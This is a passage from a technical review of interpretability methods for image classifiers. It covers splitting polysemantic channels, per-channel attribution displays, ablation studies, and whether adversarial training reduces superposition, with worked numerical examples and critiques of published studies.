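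Building the parts into the network lets researchers switch them off. Bağcı and colleagues did this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They set to zero all the parts that supported a chosen object, such as a cake. The object disappeared from 69% of the descriptions, and 56% of the other objects remained. Doing the same with the original units removed the object from only 19% of the descriptions and kept 78% of the others. Neither Hesse and colleagues nor Dreyer and colleagues report such an experiment, so it is still unknown whether removing a "clock" part from a convolutional channel would affect clocks more than anything else.

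### Do different routes mean different concepts?

All three methods rely on the assumption that a channel detects each of its subjects through a separate pathway, and they treat separate pathways as evidence that the channel has more than one subject. That inference doesn't follow, because a channel can also detect one kind of thing through several pathways. InceptionV1's dog-head channel, for example, uses different pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads.

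Suppose that this channel receives contributions of 4 from the left pathway, 0 from the right pathway and 1 from a fur channel for a left-facing dog, and 0, 4 and 1 for a right-facing dog. The cosine between the two lists is 1/17, or about 0.06, far lower than the 0.47 for clocks and cauliflowers. PURE and DUNE would probably divide the channel into left-facing and right-facing dogs. The split could be a useful description of how the channel works, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the channel is polysemantic.

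Hesse and colleagues partly avoid this mistake by using class labels. Photographs of any breed show dogs facing both ways, so the average for every breed would be about (2, 2, 1), and the cosine between two breeds would be 1. But the labels help only with differences that average out within a class. A channel for balls might respond to golf balls because of their dimples and to basketballs because of their colour and dark seams. The two class averages would then differ, so the definition would count the channel as polysemantic even though it responds to balls in general. Averaging can also hide a real mixture if both subjects are common in photographs of the same class.

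Researchers can also split *multifaceted* channels by removing weights instead of grouping attributions. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) looks for the smallest part of a network that preserves a channel's response to chosen images. For a channel that responds to terriers and metal cylinders, it extracted a separate circuit for each, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the relevant kernels (a kernel holds the weights from one channel to another). But the same method also divided a circle detector into circuits that detect simpler parts of the circle, and few people would call that channel polysemantic.

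In *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a student project on AlexNet, Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan give the argument for the assumption. If a channel responds to something porcupines and dogs share, its responses to the two should be hard to separate. They separated a channel's responses to dogs and stripes by training a mask that removes most of the network's weights. However, they trained the mask to keep the channel active for one group and inactive for other images. Such a mask could probably also separate left-facing dogs from right-facing ones, so its success is weak evidence that the groups are different concepts.

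The number of groups found in a unit can't be read as a count of concepts, because it depends on the method's settings. Bağcı and colleagues obtained an average of about 4, 8 or 11 groups per unit from the same layer of DINOv2 by changing how many positions the method examined and how small a group could be. With the settings that gave about four groups, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 units.

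Later layers might offer a better test. When a clock activates channel 1660, it also raises the score for cauliflower, so we would expect other channels to lower that score. A channel for dog heads facing either way needs no such correction when it helps identify a breed. If researchers found channels that regularly cancel the effect of either subject on the other's score, this would support the claim that the network itself has to distinguish the two subjects.

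The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, when two unrelated subjects share a route. In the earlier example of superposition, a terrier gave four dog channels the values (4, 0, 0, 0), and a car gave them (2, 2, 2, 2). Suppose a channel in the next layer reads all four with a weight of 1. The cosine between the two lists is 0.5, so the channel narrowly fails to count as polysemantic. If it is split anyway, and $\rho$ is above 0.5, the first input goes to the terrier part and the other three to the car part. A car then gives 2 in the terrier part and 6 in the car part, so the terrier part still responds to cars.

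The terrier readout with negative weights from that example would avoid this error. Splitting can't produce one like it, because each part gets only a share of the original weights, never a weight of the opposite sign. These methods therefore work best when the layer before the mixed channel already separates the subjects, as mixed4c does with cars and dogs. If that layer is also in superposition, the parts carry over some of its interference.

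### One feature in many pieces

Splitting channels one at a time also doesn't reunite a feature that is spread over many of them. Even if we could cleanly divide each of the four dog channels into a dog part and a car part, a car would activate four car parts, and the methods wouldn't identify them as pieces of one feature. A sparse autoencoder could find the car feature as a single direction because it takes all the channels as input together.

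Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that parts of different units may represent the same concept. They suggest using correlated activations to find and remove duplicates, but the sum of the parts would then no longer be exact. DUNE therefore avoids the errors of an autoencoder, but its users must still choose between an exact split and a short list of features.

The split of channel 1660 doesn't show superposition either, because mixed axes could also explain it. The network adds the new channels together before the next step, so the split gives later layers no new information.

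These methods would miss some spread-out features entirely. PURE uses only a channel's 100 strongest images, so it would miss a car signal half as strong as the dog signal if there were enough dog photographs to fill those 100 places. DUNE covers a much wider range of activations and has a better chance of finding the car signal. Hesse and colleagues' method would miss other features because it includes only channels that contribute more than 3% of a class's logit. If 40 channels contributed equally to the logit for a class of car, each would contribute 2.5%, and the method would count none of them as relevant to cars.

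## Explaining one image's label by its channels

Polysemantic channels cause the most trouble when someone wants to know why a network gave a photograph its label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addresses this question with a display that ranks channels by their attribution to a class, next to pictures of what they detect. Because of the pictures, readers may take the display for a ranking of features such as ears and wheels. If features share channels, a ranking of the features can be very different from the ranking of channels.

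### A puppy and a kitten

The example photograph shows a puppy and a kitten, and the display compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat". It pairs each channel of mixed4d with a feature visualization, so that readers see a floppy ear instead of a channel number. It selects channels by their attribution to the two classes. Pointing at a channel shows a heatmap of where it was active in the photograph.

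Google's *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, a short announcement of the article, uses floppy-ear detectors as its example of channels that affect the choice between the two labels. InceptionV1 has several of these detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long an ear they respond to and in what surrounds it. Even a simple feature like a floppy ear can therefore account for several channels in the ranking.

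The choice of layer matters. *Feature Visualization* reports that channels with several unrelated subjects start to appear in mixed4d, and Olah and colleagues traced the car signal into dog channels in the same layer.

### Limits that the article acknowledges

Some of the limits apply whether or not channels are mixed. A channel's total leaves out where it was active, and a position's total leaves out which channels were active there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both kinds of total extremely lossy. Keeping every value separate would avoid this loss, but a layer has tens of thousands of values. Even with one total per channel, checking the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly would take hours.

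The article also discusses whether a channel means the same thing in different photographs, and mentions channels that respond to both cats and cars. It suggests showing several visualizations for such a channel, or replacing the channels with other directions that separate the subjects better. It doesn't apply either approach to the puppy and kitten.

The attribution method is another concern, because a network's output can depend on combinations of channels. Suppose a later channel computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-3)$ from two earlier channels, and both $p$ and $q$ are 2, so its value is 1. If we start from zero and turn on $p$ first, the value stays at 0 until $q$ is also on, so $q$ seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, $p$ does. The article calls this path dependence. Activation times gradient gives 2 to each channel, and the total of 4 exceeds the true value by the constant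 3. The article considers attribution between adjacent layers well founded, and reports that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from the input. Three more inception modules lie between mixed4d and the class scores, so the scores in the display are approximations.

By the article's own standard, an interface shouldn't mislead users about the network. Under superposition, the display can mislead them even if every number in it is exact.

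### Features in rows, channels in columns

To see why, write the activation vector at one position as a sum of features, each with a strength $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$:

$$a_c = \sum_i f_i\,d_{ic} + b_c + \varepsilon_c.$$

Here $d_{ic}$ is the entry of direction $i$ for channel $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_c$ is whatever the features fail to explain. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to channel $c$, each pair of a feature and a channel has its own contribution:

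$$T_{ic} = f_i\,d_{ic}\,g_c.$$

These contributions form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each channel. The sum of a column is

$$\sum_i T_{ic} = (a_c - b_c - \varepsilon_c)\,g_c,$$

which is the channel attribution, apart from the constant and the error. The sum of a row is

$$\sum_c T_{ic} = f_i\,(d_i\cdot g),$$

which is the feature attribution. If the strength of feature $i$ rises by 1, the activation vector moves by $d_i$ and the logit rises by $d_i\cdot g$. Adding up over positions gives one table for the whole photograph, and its rows and columns have the same total.

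As an invented example, take a photograph of a car and a cat, the logit for "minivan", and a layer with 20 channels. The feature directions have length one:

- Wheel is 0.6 in channel 1 and 0.8 in channel 3.
- Car front is 0.6 in channel 1 and 0.8 in channel 2.
- Cat face is 0.8 in channel 2 and 0.6 in channel 4.
- Car body is 0.25 in each of channels 5 to 20.

Each feature appears at its own position. The car body has strength 4 and the others have strength 2. The gradient is 1 for channel 1, 0.5 for channel 3, −0.5 for channel 4 and 0.2 for each of channels 5 to 20. For channel 2, the gradient is 0.5 at the car front and −0.5 at the cat's face. For example, the car front's contribution through channel 1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2.

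| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channels 5–20, each | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Car front | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cat face | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Car body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Channel attribution | 2.4 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Channel 1 has the highest score, 2.4, with half coming from the wheel and half from the car front. If the channel's picture shows a wheel, a reader will attribute the whole score to wheels and may not learn that the car front mattered.

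Channel 2 scores 0 even though it was strongly active at both the car front and the cat's face. Its two contributions cancel because the gradient has opposite signs at the two positions, which ReLUs in later layers can cause. Suppose channel 2 feeds a later car channel and a later cat channel, both with weight 0.5, and the "minivan" logit rises by 1 per unit of the car channel and falls by 1 per unit of the cat channel. Only the car channel is on at the car front, so the gradient there is 0.5, and only the cat channel is on at the cat's face, so the gradient there is −0.5. This cancellation can't happen in mixed5b when both subjects raise a channel, because the network averages each mixed5b channel over the image before computing the class scores, which makes the gradient the same at every position.

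The car body is the most important feature, contributing 3.2 of the total of 5.8, but none of the three channels with the largest scores (1, 3 and 4) carries it. A feature that contributes $R$ equally through $k$ channels adds only $R/k$ to each channel's score, so even a low cut-off like that of Hesse and colleagues can miss it.

None of this strictly requires superposition, because a mere mixing of axes could produce the same table.

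The pictures can add to the confusion. In the earlier example with four dog channels, a car at strength 4 raised each of them to 2. A later car channel weighted each by 0.5, so each dog channel contributes 1 to it. A display of this result would explain the car label with pictures of a terrier, a spaniel, a husky and a poodle, although the photograph contains no dog. The numbers would be right, but readers might well conclude that the network had mistaken the car for a dog.

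### Positive and negative parts

Reporting positive and negative contributions separately would keep channel 2 in the explanation. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) do something similar in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They study images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, and split each image into an exciting and an inhibiting part. One of their motivating questions is how a network could build a banana detector that doesn't respond to duck bills.

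But Hamblin and colleagues point out that interference between features in superposition also gives a channel both positive and negative attributions, so the two aren't necessarily evidence for and against the same thing. Scores of +0.8 and −0.8 could come from a banana detector that a duck's bill partly suppresses, or from two unrelated subjects that share the channel.

If we knew the feature directions, computing the rows would show how much each feature contributed to the logit. The columns follow from the network alone, but the rows depend on a dictionary, and learned dictionaries have errors. Two dictionaries can also divide the same column differently without any error. In the earlier example with fur, water and brick, the vector (0.71, 0.71) could be fur at strength 1, or water at strength 1 plus brick at strength 1.41. If the logit depends only on channel 1, with a gradient of 1,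 fur contributes 0.71 under the first reading. Under the second, brick contributes 1.41 and water contributes −0.71, which add up to the same total.

### Groups of channels in one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes a way to shorten the list without a dictionary. It approximates the layer's activations on one photograph as a sum of a few groups:

$$a_c(x,y)\approx\sum_k s_k(x,y)\,v_{kc}.$$

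Non-negative matrix factorization gives each group a map $s_k$ of where it is active and a pattern $v_k$ of channels, neither of which may contain negative numbers.

In the invented photograph, channels 5 to 20 are active at the same position and in the same proportions. The factorization would probably combine them into one group with an attribution of about 3.2, which would put the car body at the top of the list. The method is therefore a reasonable remedy for features that are spread thinly across many channels. However, it groups whatever occurs together in the photograph, so if the wheel and the car body covered the same positions at proportional strengths, they would also end up in one group. The groups also apply only to that photograph, and every other photograph needs its own factorization.

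With six groups from mixed4d, numbered from left to right by where in the picture they peak, the photograph of the puppy and kitten gives these attributions (differences and totals use the unrounded values):

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | −0.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 | −0.3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
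| 6 | −2.1 | 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Total | 4.4 | −0.2 | 4.5 |

The ratio between the probabilities of two classes depends only on the difference between their logits, so the last column shows how each group affects the choice between them. Group 3 lowers both logits but slightly favors the Labrador because it lowers the cat's more. Group 4 raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A ranking of groups or channels for only one class would hide both facts.

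The article also describes a variant that makes the groups in successive layers compatible. As a side effect, it tends to separate a channel's activations when their attributions differ from place to place. This would help with channel 2, whose responses to the car front and the cat's face would tend to fall into different groups.

### One photograph or an average of many

Mixing and cancellation are less common in the explanation of a single photograph than the table might suggest, because they require both subjects to be present. Suppose two subjects appear in photographs independently, each with probability $p$. Among the photographs that contain at least one of them, the share that contains both is

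$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If two subjects appear independently, and each appears in 5% of photographs, 2.6% of the photographs that contain at least one of them contain both. If each appears in 30%, the figure is 18%. For a channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, a person can usually look at the photograph and see which one is there.

The activations that Hesse and colleagues measured after splitting channels support this. The layer they studied comes just before the average over the image, so the gradient is the same at every position. A channel's attribution therefore divides among its parts in the same proportions as its activation. On photographs of either class, the part for that class accounted for almost all of the channel's score, and the part for the other class had only a small negative share. This holds only for the two classes used to split each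 channel. One could divide an attribution in the same way among the parts that Bağcı and colleagues built. They report how coherent those parts are, but not how much an explanation of a particular label changes when the parts replace the channel.

Identifying the subject by eye can still go wrong. A heatmap shows where a channel responded, but *Feature Accentuation* (2024) argues that this isn't enough to tell what the network recognized there. A channel that responds to the front of a car might be responding to the headlights, the shine of the paint or the number plate. If the channel has a rare second subject that nobody has noticed, the reader will attribute its response to the subject they know.

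When scores are averaged over many photographs, a channel's contributions can cancel even if the two subjects never appear together. Suppose channel 2 contributes 0.8 to the "minivan" logit in the 40 photographs out of 100 that contain a car front, and −0.8 in another 40 that contain a cat. Its average contribution is 0, although it affected the logit in 80 of the photographs. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.64, which shows that the channel matters but not why, and there is no single photograph to inspect for the reason. A channel that contributes 0.64 in every photograph for a single reason would have the same average.

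Hesse and colleagues count the photographs in which a channel passes a threshold. This helps a little, because it excludes channels whose high average comes from a few extreme cases.

Averages have the advantage that they can move thinly spread features up the ranking. If every photograph of a minivan shows the car body, each of the body's sixteen channels contributes an average of 0.2. Channel 3 contributes 0.8 when a wheel is visible, but if only a fifth of the photographs show one, its average is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which ranks below the sixteen channels. Those channels still appear as separate entries, however, and their pictures might show dogs.

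### Switching off a shared channel

An attribution can be checked by setting the channel to zero and measuring the change in the logit. To a first approximation, the logit falls by $a_c g_c$, which is the channel's attribution. Ablation therefore tests the linear approximation, but it doesn't separate the features that share the channel. In the invented photograph, setting channel 2 to zero removes 0.8 of support from the car front and 0.8 of opposition from the cat's face, so the predicted change in the logit is zero.

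Ablating a channel also removes only part of each feature. If a feature has strength $f$ and a direction of length one, and its entry for the ablated channel is $d_c$, reading along its direction afterwards gives

$$f\,(1-d_c^2).$$

Switching off channel 2, where the car front has an entry of 0.8, lowers the car front's reading from 2 to 0.72. The car body has an entry of 0.25 in each of its channels, so switching off one lowers its reading by only 6%, and halving the reading takes eight. If those eight channels also carry dog features, switching them off damages the dog features too. Removing only one feature means subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation vector, which again requires knowing the direction $d_i$.

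Studies of ablation in real networks at first seemed to disagree about whether single channels matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off feature maps in convolutional networks for the datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared the damage with each channel's class selectivity,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

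where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. Switching off highly selective channels did no more damage than switching off unselective ones. On CIFAR-10, it even tended to do less, with a correlation of −0.43.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found the same for overall accuracy but larger effects on single classes. They used an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and switched off a channel in the last convolutional layer that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The two studies are compatible, because a 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. More than half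 of the channels in that layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. Taking each channel's largest drop among 365 classes exaggerates its typical effect, but each class had 200 test photographs, so a drop of that size still means that at least 20 more were misclassified.

Zhou and colleagues also switched off several channels one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of channels had a negligible effect. A class therefore depends strongly on a few channels, not just one.

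Neither study directly shows what happens when a polysemantic channel is missing, because class selectivity doesn't measure whether a channel responds to a single feature. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 10 for digital clocks, 10 for cauliflowers and 0 for the other 998 ImageNet classes. Its selectivity is 0.998, almost the maximum, although it responds to two unrelated things. A channel that responds only to fur, with an average of 10 for each of 120 dog breeds and 0 for the other classes, has a selectivity of only 0.79. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they studied selectivity for classes, not features.

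The list of damaged classes is more informative than the selectivity score, but it also needs interpretation. One channel in the study by Zhou and colleagues mattered for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The channel responds to trade signs on a white background, which all three can have, so the list looks more mixed than the channel is. The network also became slightly more accurate on a few classes when a channel was removed. Interference from the channel could explain this, but Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful pattern in these classes, and small gains among hundreds of classes could easily be chance.

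An ablation that does little damage is weak evidence that a channel is unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that results for single units can mislead because other units may carry the same information. This probably applies to InceptionV1's several floppy-ear detectors, since the others remain when one is ablated. Redundancy may also partly explain why *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) found only a weak relationship between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any class, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Many highly selective units had little effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some units that mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none.

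The value that replaces a channel's activation also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. This makes sense for a shared channel, because an average value at every position is a small false signal for all the features that use it. Attribution scores also depend on the value used for comparison. If a channel with an average of 2 has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, its score is +1 compared with zero but −1 compared with its average.

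### Tracing one channel back to the pixels

Another weakness of the display is that its heatmap shows where a channel was active but not where it helped or hurt the class. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. Each channel's share of the score, called its relevance, is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a channel has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs receive 2 and 1. (The result depends on which of several rules we use for negative contributions.) After all the layers, each pixel has a share of the score.

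Concept relevance propagation pauses this process at one layer, sets the relevance of all but one chosen channel to zero, and then continues to the pixels. The heatmap shows which parts of the photograph affected the class through that channel. For channel 2 in the invented example, a suitable rule would give a positive area at the car front and a negative one at the cat's face, so the heatmap would show both contributions even though they sum to zero.

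The method also illustrates a channel with the photographs in which it was most relevant to a given class, rather than those that activate it most. The strongest activations of a mixed channel might all come from photographs of cats, but the photographs in which it was most relevant to "minivan" should show car fronts. This works well when a channel supports different classes through different subjects. If both subjects support the same class, as the wheel and the car front do in channel 1, the most relevant photographs could still contain either.

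It doesn't solve the problem of thinly spread features. One can keep several channels at once, and a heatmap for channels 5 to 20 together would show the car body, but someone has to know that those sixteen channels belong together. A person who starts from the top of the ranking would look at channels 1, 3 and 4 and could easily stop there.

### What a channel score supports

A channel's score estimates how much the channel's activity on this photograph raised or lowered the logit. The estimate is exact for channels in the last layer before the average, and we can check it for earlier channels by switching them off. We can use the scores to decide which channels to inspect first, or to predict the effect of editing one. If we compute the scores from the difference between two labels' logits, they also show which channels favored one label over the other.

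To conclude from this that the network detected a particular subject, we have to show that the subject caused the response. The heatmap and the photograph often make this plausible, and a simple intervention can test it. For channel 1, covering the wheel would lower the score from 2.4 to about 1.2, so the wheel accounts for only about half of it. In a real network, covering part of the image also changes other channels and the gradients, so the results are approximate. Still, a score that barely changes would be strong evidence against the proposed subject.

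We can conclude much less from a low score. Channel 2's score of 0 doesn't mean that the car front and the cat's face were unimportant, and the network may have used the car body even though no car-body channel is at the top of the list. To claim that a network didn't use a feature, we would have to estimate the feature's direction, remove the feature from the activation vector and find that the logit hardly changes.

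## Adversarial training as a test of superposition

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier gives it a different one. Adversarial training generates such images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. If features overlap in superposition, the overlap should make a classifier easier to fool in this way, and adversarial training should therefore reduce it. Researchers can check the second prediction on a real classifier if they can estimate how much superposition it has.

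In ordinary photographs, few features are active together, so a negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove the interference. An attack can change many features slightly, each in the direction that adds to the same false reading. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and a later channel subtracts 0.2 from its reading. If two of the others are active at strength 1, the false reading is 0.1, and the ReLU removes it. If an attacker raises all 100 by 0.1, the false reading is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and 0.3 remains after the subtraction.

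More generally, changing each feature $j$ by $\delta_j$ moves the reading of feature $i$ by $\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)\,\delta_j$. If all directions have length one and the list of changes has length $\eta$, the largest possible movement is

$$\eta\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{C_i}},$$

where $C_i$ is the capacity that Scherlis and colleagues defined, the fraction of a dimension that feature $i$ takes up. The reading of a feature with its own dimension can move by $\eta$, and that of a feature with a fifth of a dimension by 2.24$\eta$.

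Elhage and colleagues found this effect in their toy models. With attacks a tenth as large as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Toy models under attack

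Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They trained 30 toy models that compress 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions, with features active between 10% and 100% of the time. They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, estimated from the lengths of the feature directions. They measured vulnerability by how much a small attack increased the reconstruction error.

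Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability to adversarial attacks. With the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a stronger attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features settled into opposite pairs, and Gorton and Lewis don't have a tested explanation for this. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition.

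Their second experiment is less affected by that problem. They trained new models at the same sparsity levels and gave ordinary and attacked inputs equal weight in the loss. These models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack. They were also often more robust than expected from the number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number.

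These models take features as their inputs. An attack can do damage only by changing those features directly or by exploiting interference between them, so adversarial training has little to reduce besides interference. An image classifier takes pixels as its input and can be vulnerable for other reasons.

### ResNet-18 on ImageNet

To test a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the features of these networks, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. With more superposition, an autoencoder has more features to represent, and more of them are active at once, so its error should be higher. They allowed the autoencoders 8, 16 or 32 active dictionary features, and at each limit the more robust networks had lower errors.

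Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but one possibility is that fewer features are active at a time. Suppose a layer has 200 channels and gives each feature its own channel, with 16 features active at strength 1 at every position. An autoencoder limited to 8 active features misses half of the squared activation. If adversarial training leaves only 8 features active at a time, the error falls to zero, although no features overlapped before or after. Shi and colleagues also point out that the proxy has untested confounds.

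Attacked images activated more dictionary features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 to 351 under an attack that takes many small steps, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. We would expect this if strong attacks exploit interference. However, an autoencoder might activate more features for any unfamiliar image, and Gorton and Lewis don't report a comparison with random noise of the same size.

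They also could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed. The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability therefore comes from the toy models. The ResNet-18 experiment shows at most that adversarial training reduces superposition.

### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction with a different measure and found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up each dictionary feature's activation over all images and positions. Dividing by the total for all features gives each feature a share $p_i$. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of channels $N$ gives the measure of superposition:

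$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose four features have total activations of 40, 20, 10 and 10. Their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 1.213. The effective number of features is $e^{1.213}$ = 3.36, so $\psi$ is 1.68 in a layer with two channels and 0.84 in a layer with four. The effective number would be 4 if the shares were equal, and close to 1 if one feature had nearly all the activation.

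Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of channels that could carry the features without interference, so a ratio above 1 indicates superposition. But $F$ can underestimate that number. If four features have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $F$ is 2.56, and in a layer with three channels the ratio is 0.85. Four directions can't all be at right angles in three dimensions, so some of these features must overlap. $F$ is too low here because the entropy gives rare features little weight, although each needs a full dimension to avoid interference, just as a common feature does.

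The measure worked well on 100 toy models with 20 features and five units, where its value from the autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with a reference value from the model's own weights. The length-based measure that Gorton and Lewis used on their toy models failed when Bereska and colleagues applied it to the weights of an autoencoder, which suggests it wouldn't work for real networks.

### Abundance and scarcity

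Bereska and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They varied the strength of the attacks used in training, the number of classes and the size of the network. The effective number of features changed as follows, compared with the same network without adversarial training:

| Network | Data | Effect of adversarial training |
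|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional and fully connected networks | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2 classes | Rises, at most to about double |
| The same | The same, 3 classes | Rises with weak attacks, then falls with stronger ones |
| The same | The same, 10 classes | Falls by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 units or filters | MNIST | Falls for every number of classes |
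| One hidden layer with 512 units or 64 filters | MNIST | Rises, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Falls by up to half in early layers, rises up to fourfold in late ones |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Falls less in early layers, and no longer rises in late ones |

They explain these results by how much the task demands relative to the network's capacity. When the task is simple and the network has spare capacity, which they call abundance, it can add features that help it resist attacks. When the task is complex or the network is small, which they call scarcity, it drops features, as the superposition account predicts. Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST and shifted the effect towards fewer features, which supports this explanation.

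But the explanation is only approximate. Bereska and colleagues rank tasks by their number of classes and have no common scale for comparing a task's demands with a network's capacity. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, contrary to the expected trend. The explanation also treats capacity as a property of the whole network, so it doesn't account for why ResNet-18 loses features in early layers and gains them in late ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that attacks can easily exploit early layers because these respond to low-level patterns, but they haven't tested this.

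The effective number of features can also rise without a rise in superposition. Each dictionary has four features per channel, so the effective number can't exceed four times the number of channels. If it quadrupled in a layer, that layer must have started with at most one effective feature per channel, which the paper defines as no superposition. A layer that went from 0.2 effective features per channel to 0.8, for example, would have gained features without needing to overlap them. The late layers of ResNet-18 are therefore a clear counterexample only if they rose above one effective feature per channel, and the results given as multiples of the starting value don't show whether they did.

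### Two measures that can disagree

Both studies include ResNet-18, but Gorton and Lewis used networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues trained theirs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a much easier task. If task demands matter as Bereska and colleagues propose, an ImageNet network of the same size should be closer to scarcity and should lose features. Both results may therefore be right, and the loss of features on ImageNet may be one case of a more general pattern.

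The measures could also disagree about the same network. In the example with 200 channels, adversarial training reduced the number of features active at once from 16 to 8. Suppose it also raised the number of equally common features in the whole dataset from 100 to 200. The reconstruction error would fall to zero, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. The effective number of features would double, which Bereska and colleagues would count as an expansion. But there would be no superposition before or after training, because every feature would have its own channel. To find out whether the difference between the studies comes from the task or the measure, someone would have to apply both measures to the same networks.

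The conclusions also differ in strength. Gorton and Lewis claim to explain why adversarial examples exist. Bereska and colleagues reject the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they say a causal connection between superposition and robustness has yet to be established. Superposition could still cause some of the vulnerability under abundance, if the added features make up for the extra interference.

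### How the autoencoder affects the count

The effective number depends on the dictionary as much as on the network, so any error in the dictionary affects it. In the example with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, if the autoencoder splits the most common feature into two equal halves, the effective number rises from 3.36 to 4.76, although the network hasn't changed. If the autoencoder merges two features or misses one, the number falls.

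Bereska and colleagues tested how much the dictionary size matters, using a small network trained on an artificial task. With a penalty of at least 0.1 on the activations, the effective number leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting. For the adversarial experiments, they used a penalty of 0.1 and four dictionary features per channel. Because the absolute numbers depend on these settings, they recommend comparing only networks measured the same way.

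Using the same settings doesn't remove every bias, since adversarial training may change how well the autoencoder works. For instance, a penalty of 0.1 lowers an isolated feature's activation by 0.05, so a feature with a strength of 0.04 disappears. If adversarial training doubled all of a layer's activations, the same feature would have a strength of 0.08 and survive at 0.03. The effective number could then rise merely because the activations are larger. Gorton and Lewis standardized each network's activations to reduce such effects, but Bereska and colleagues don't list this step among their settings.

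### Making class directions overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study the last layer, where each class has a known direction, so they don't need autoencoders. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the layer's activation vector and $w_c$ contains the weights for that class. They insert a bottleneck just before the logits. If it has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the class directions have to overlap.

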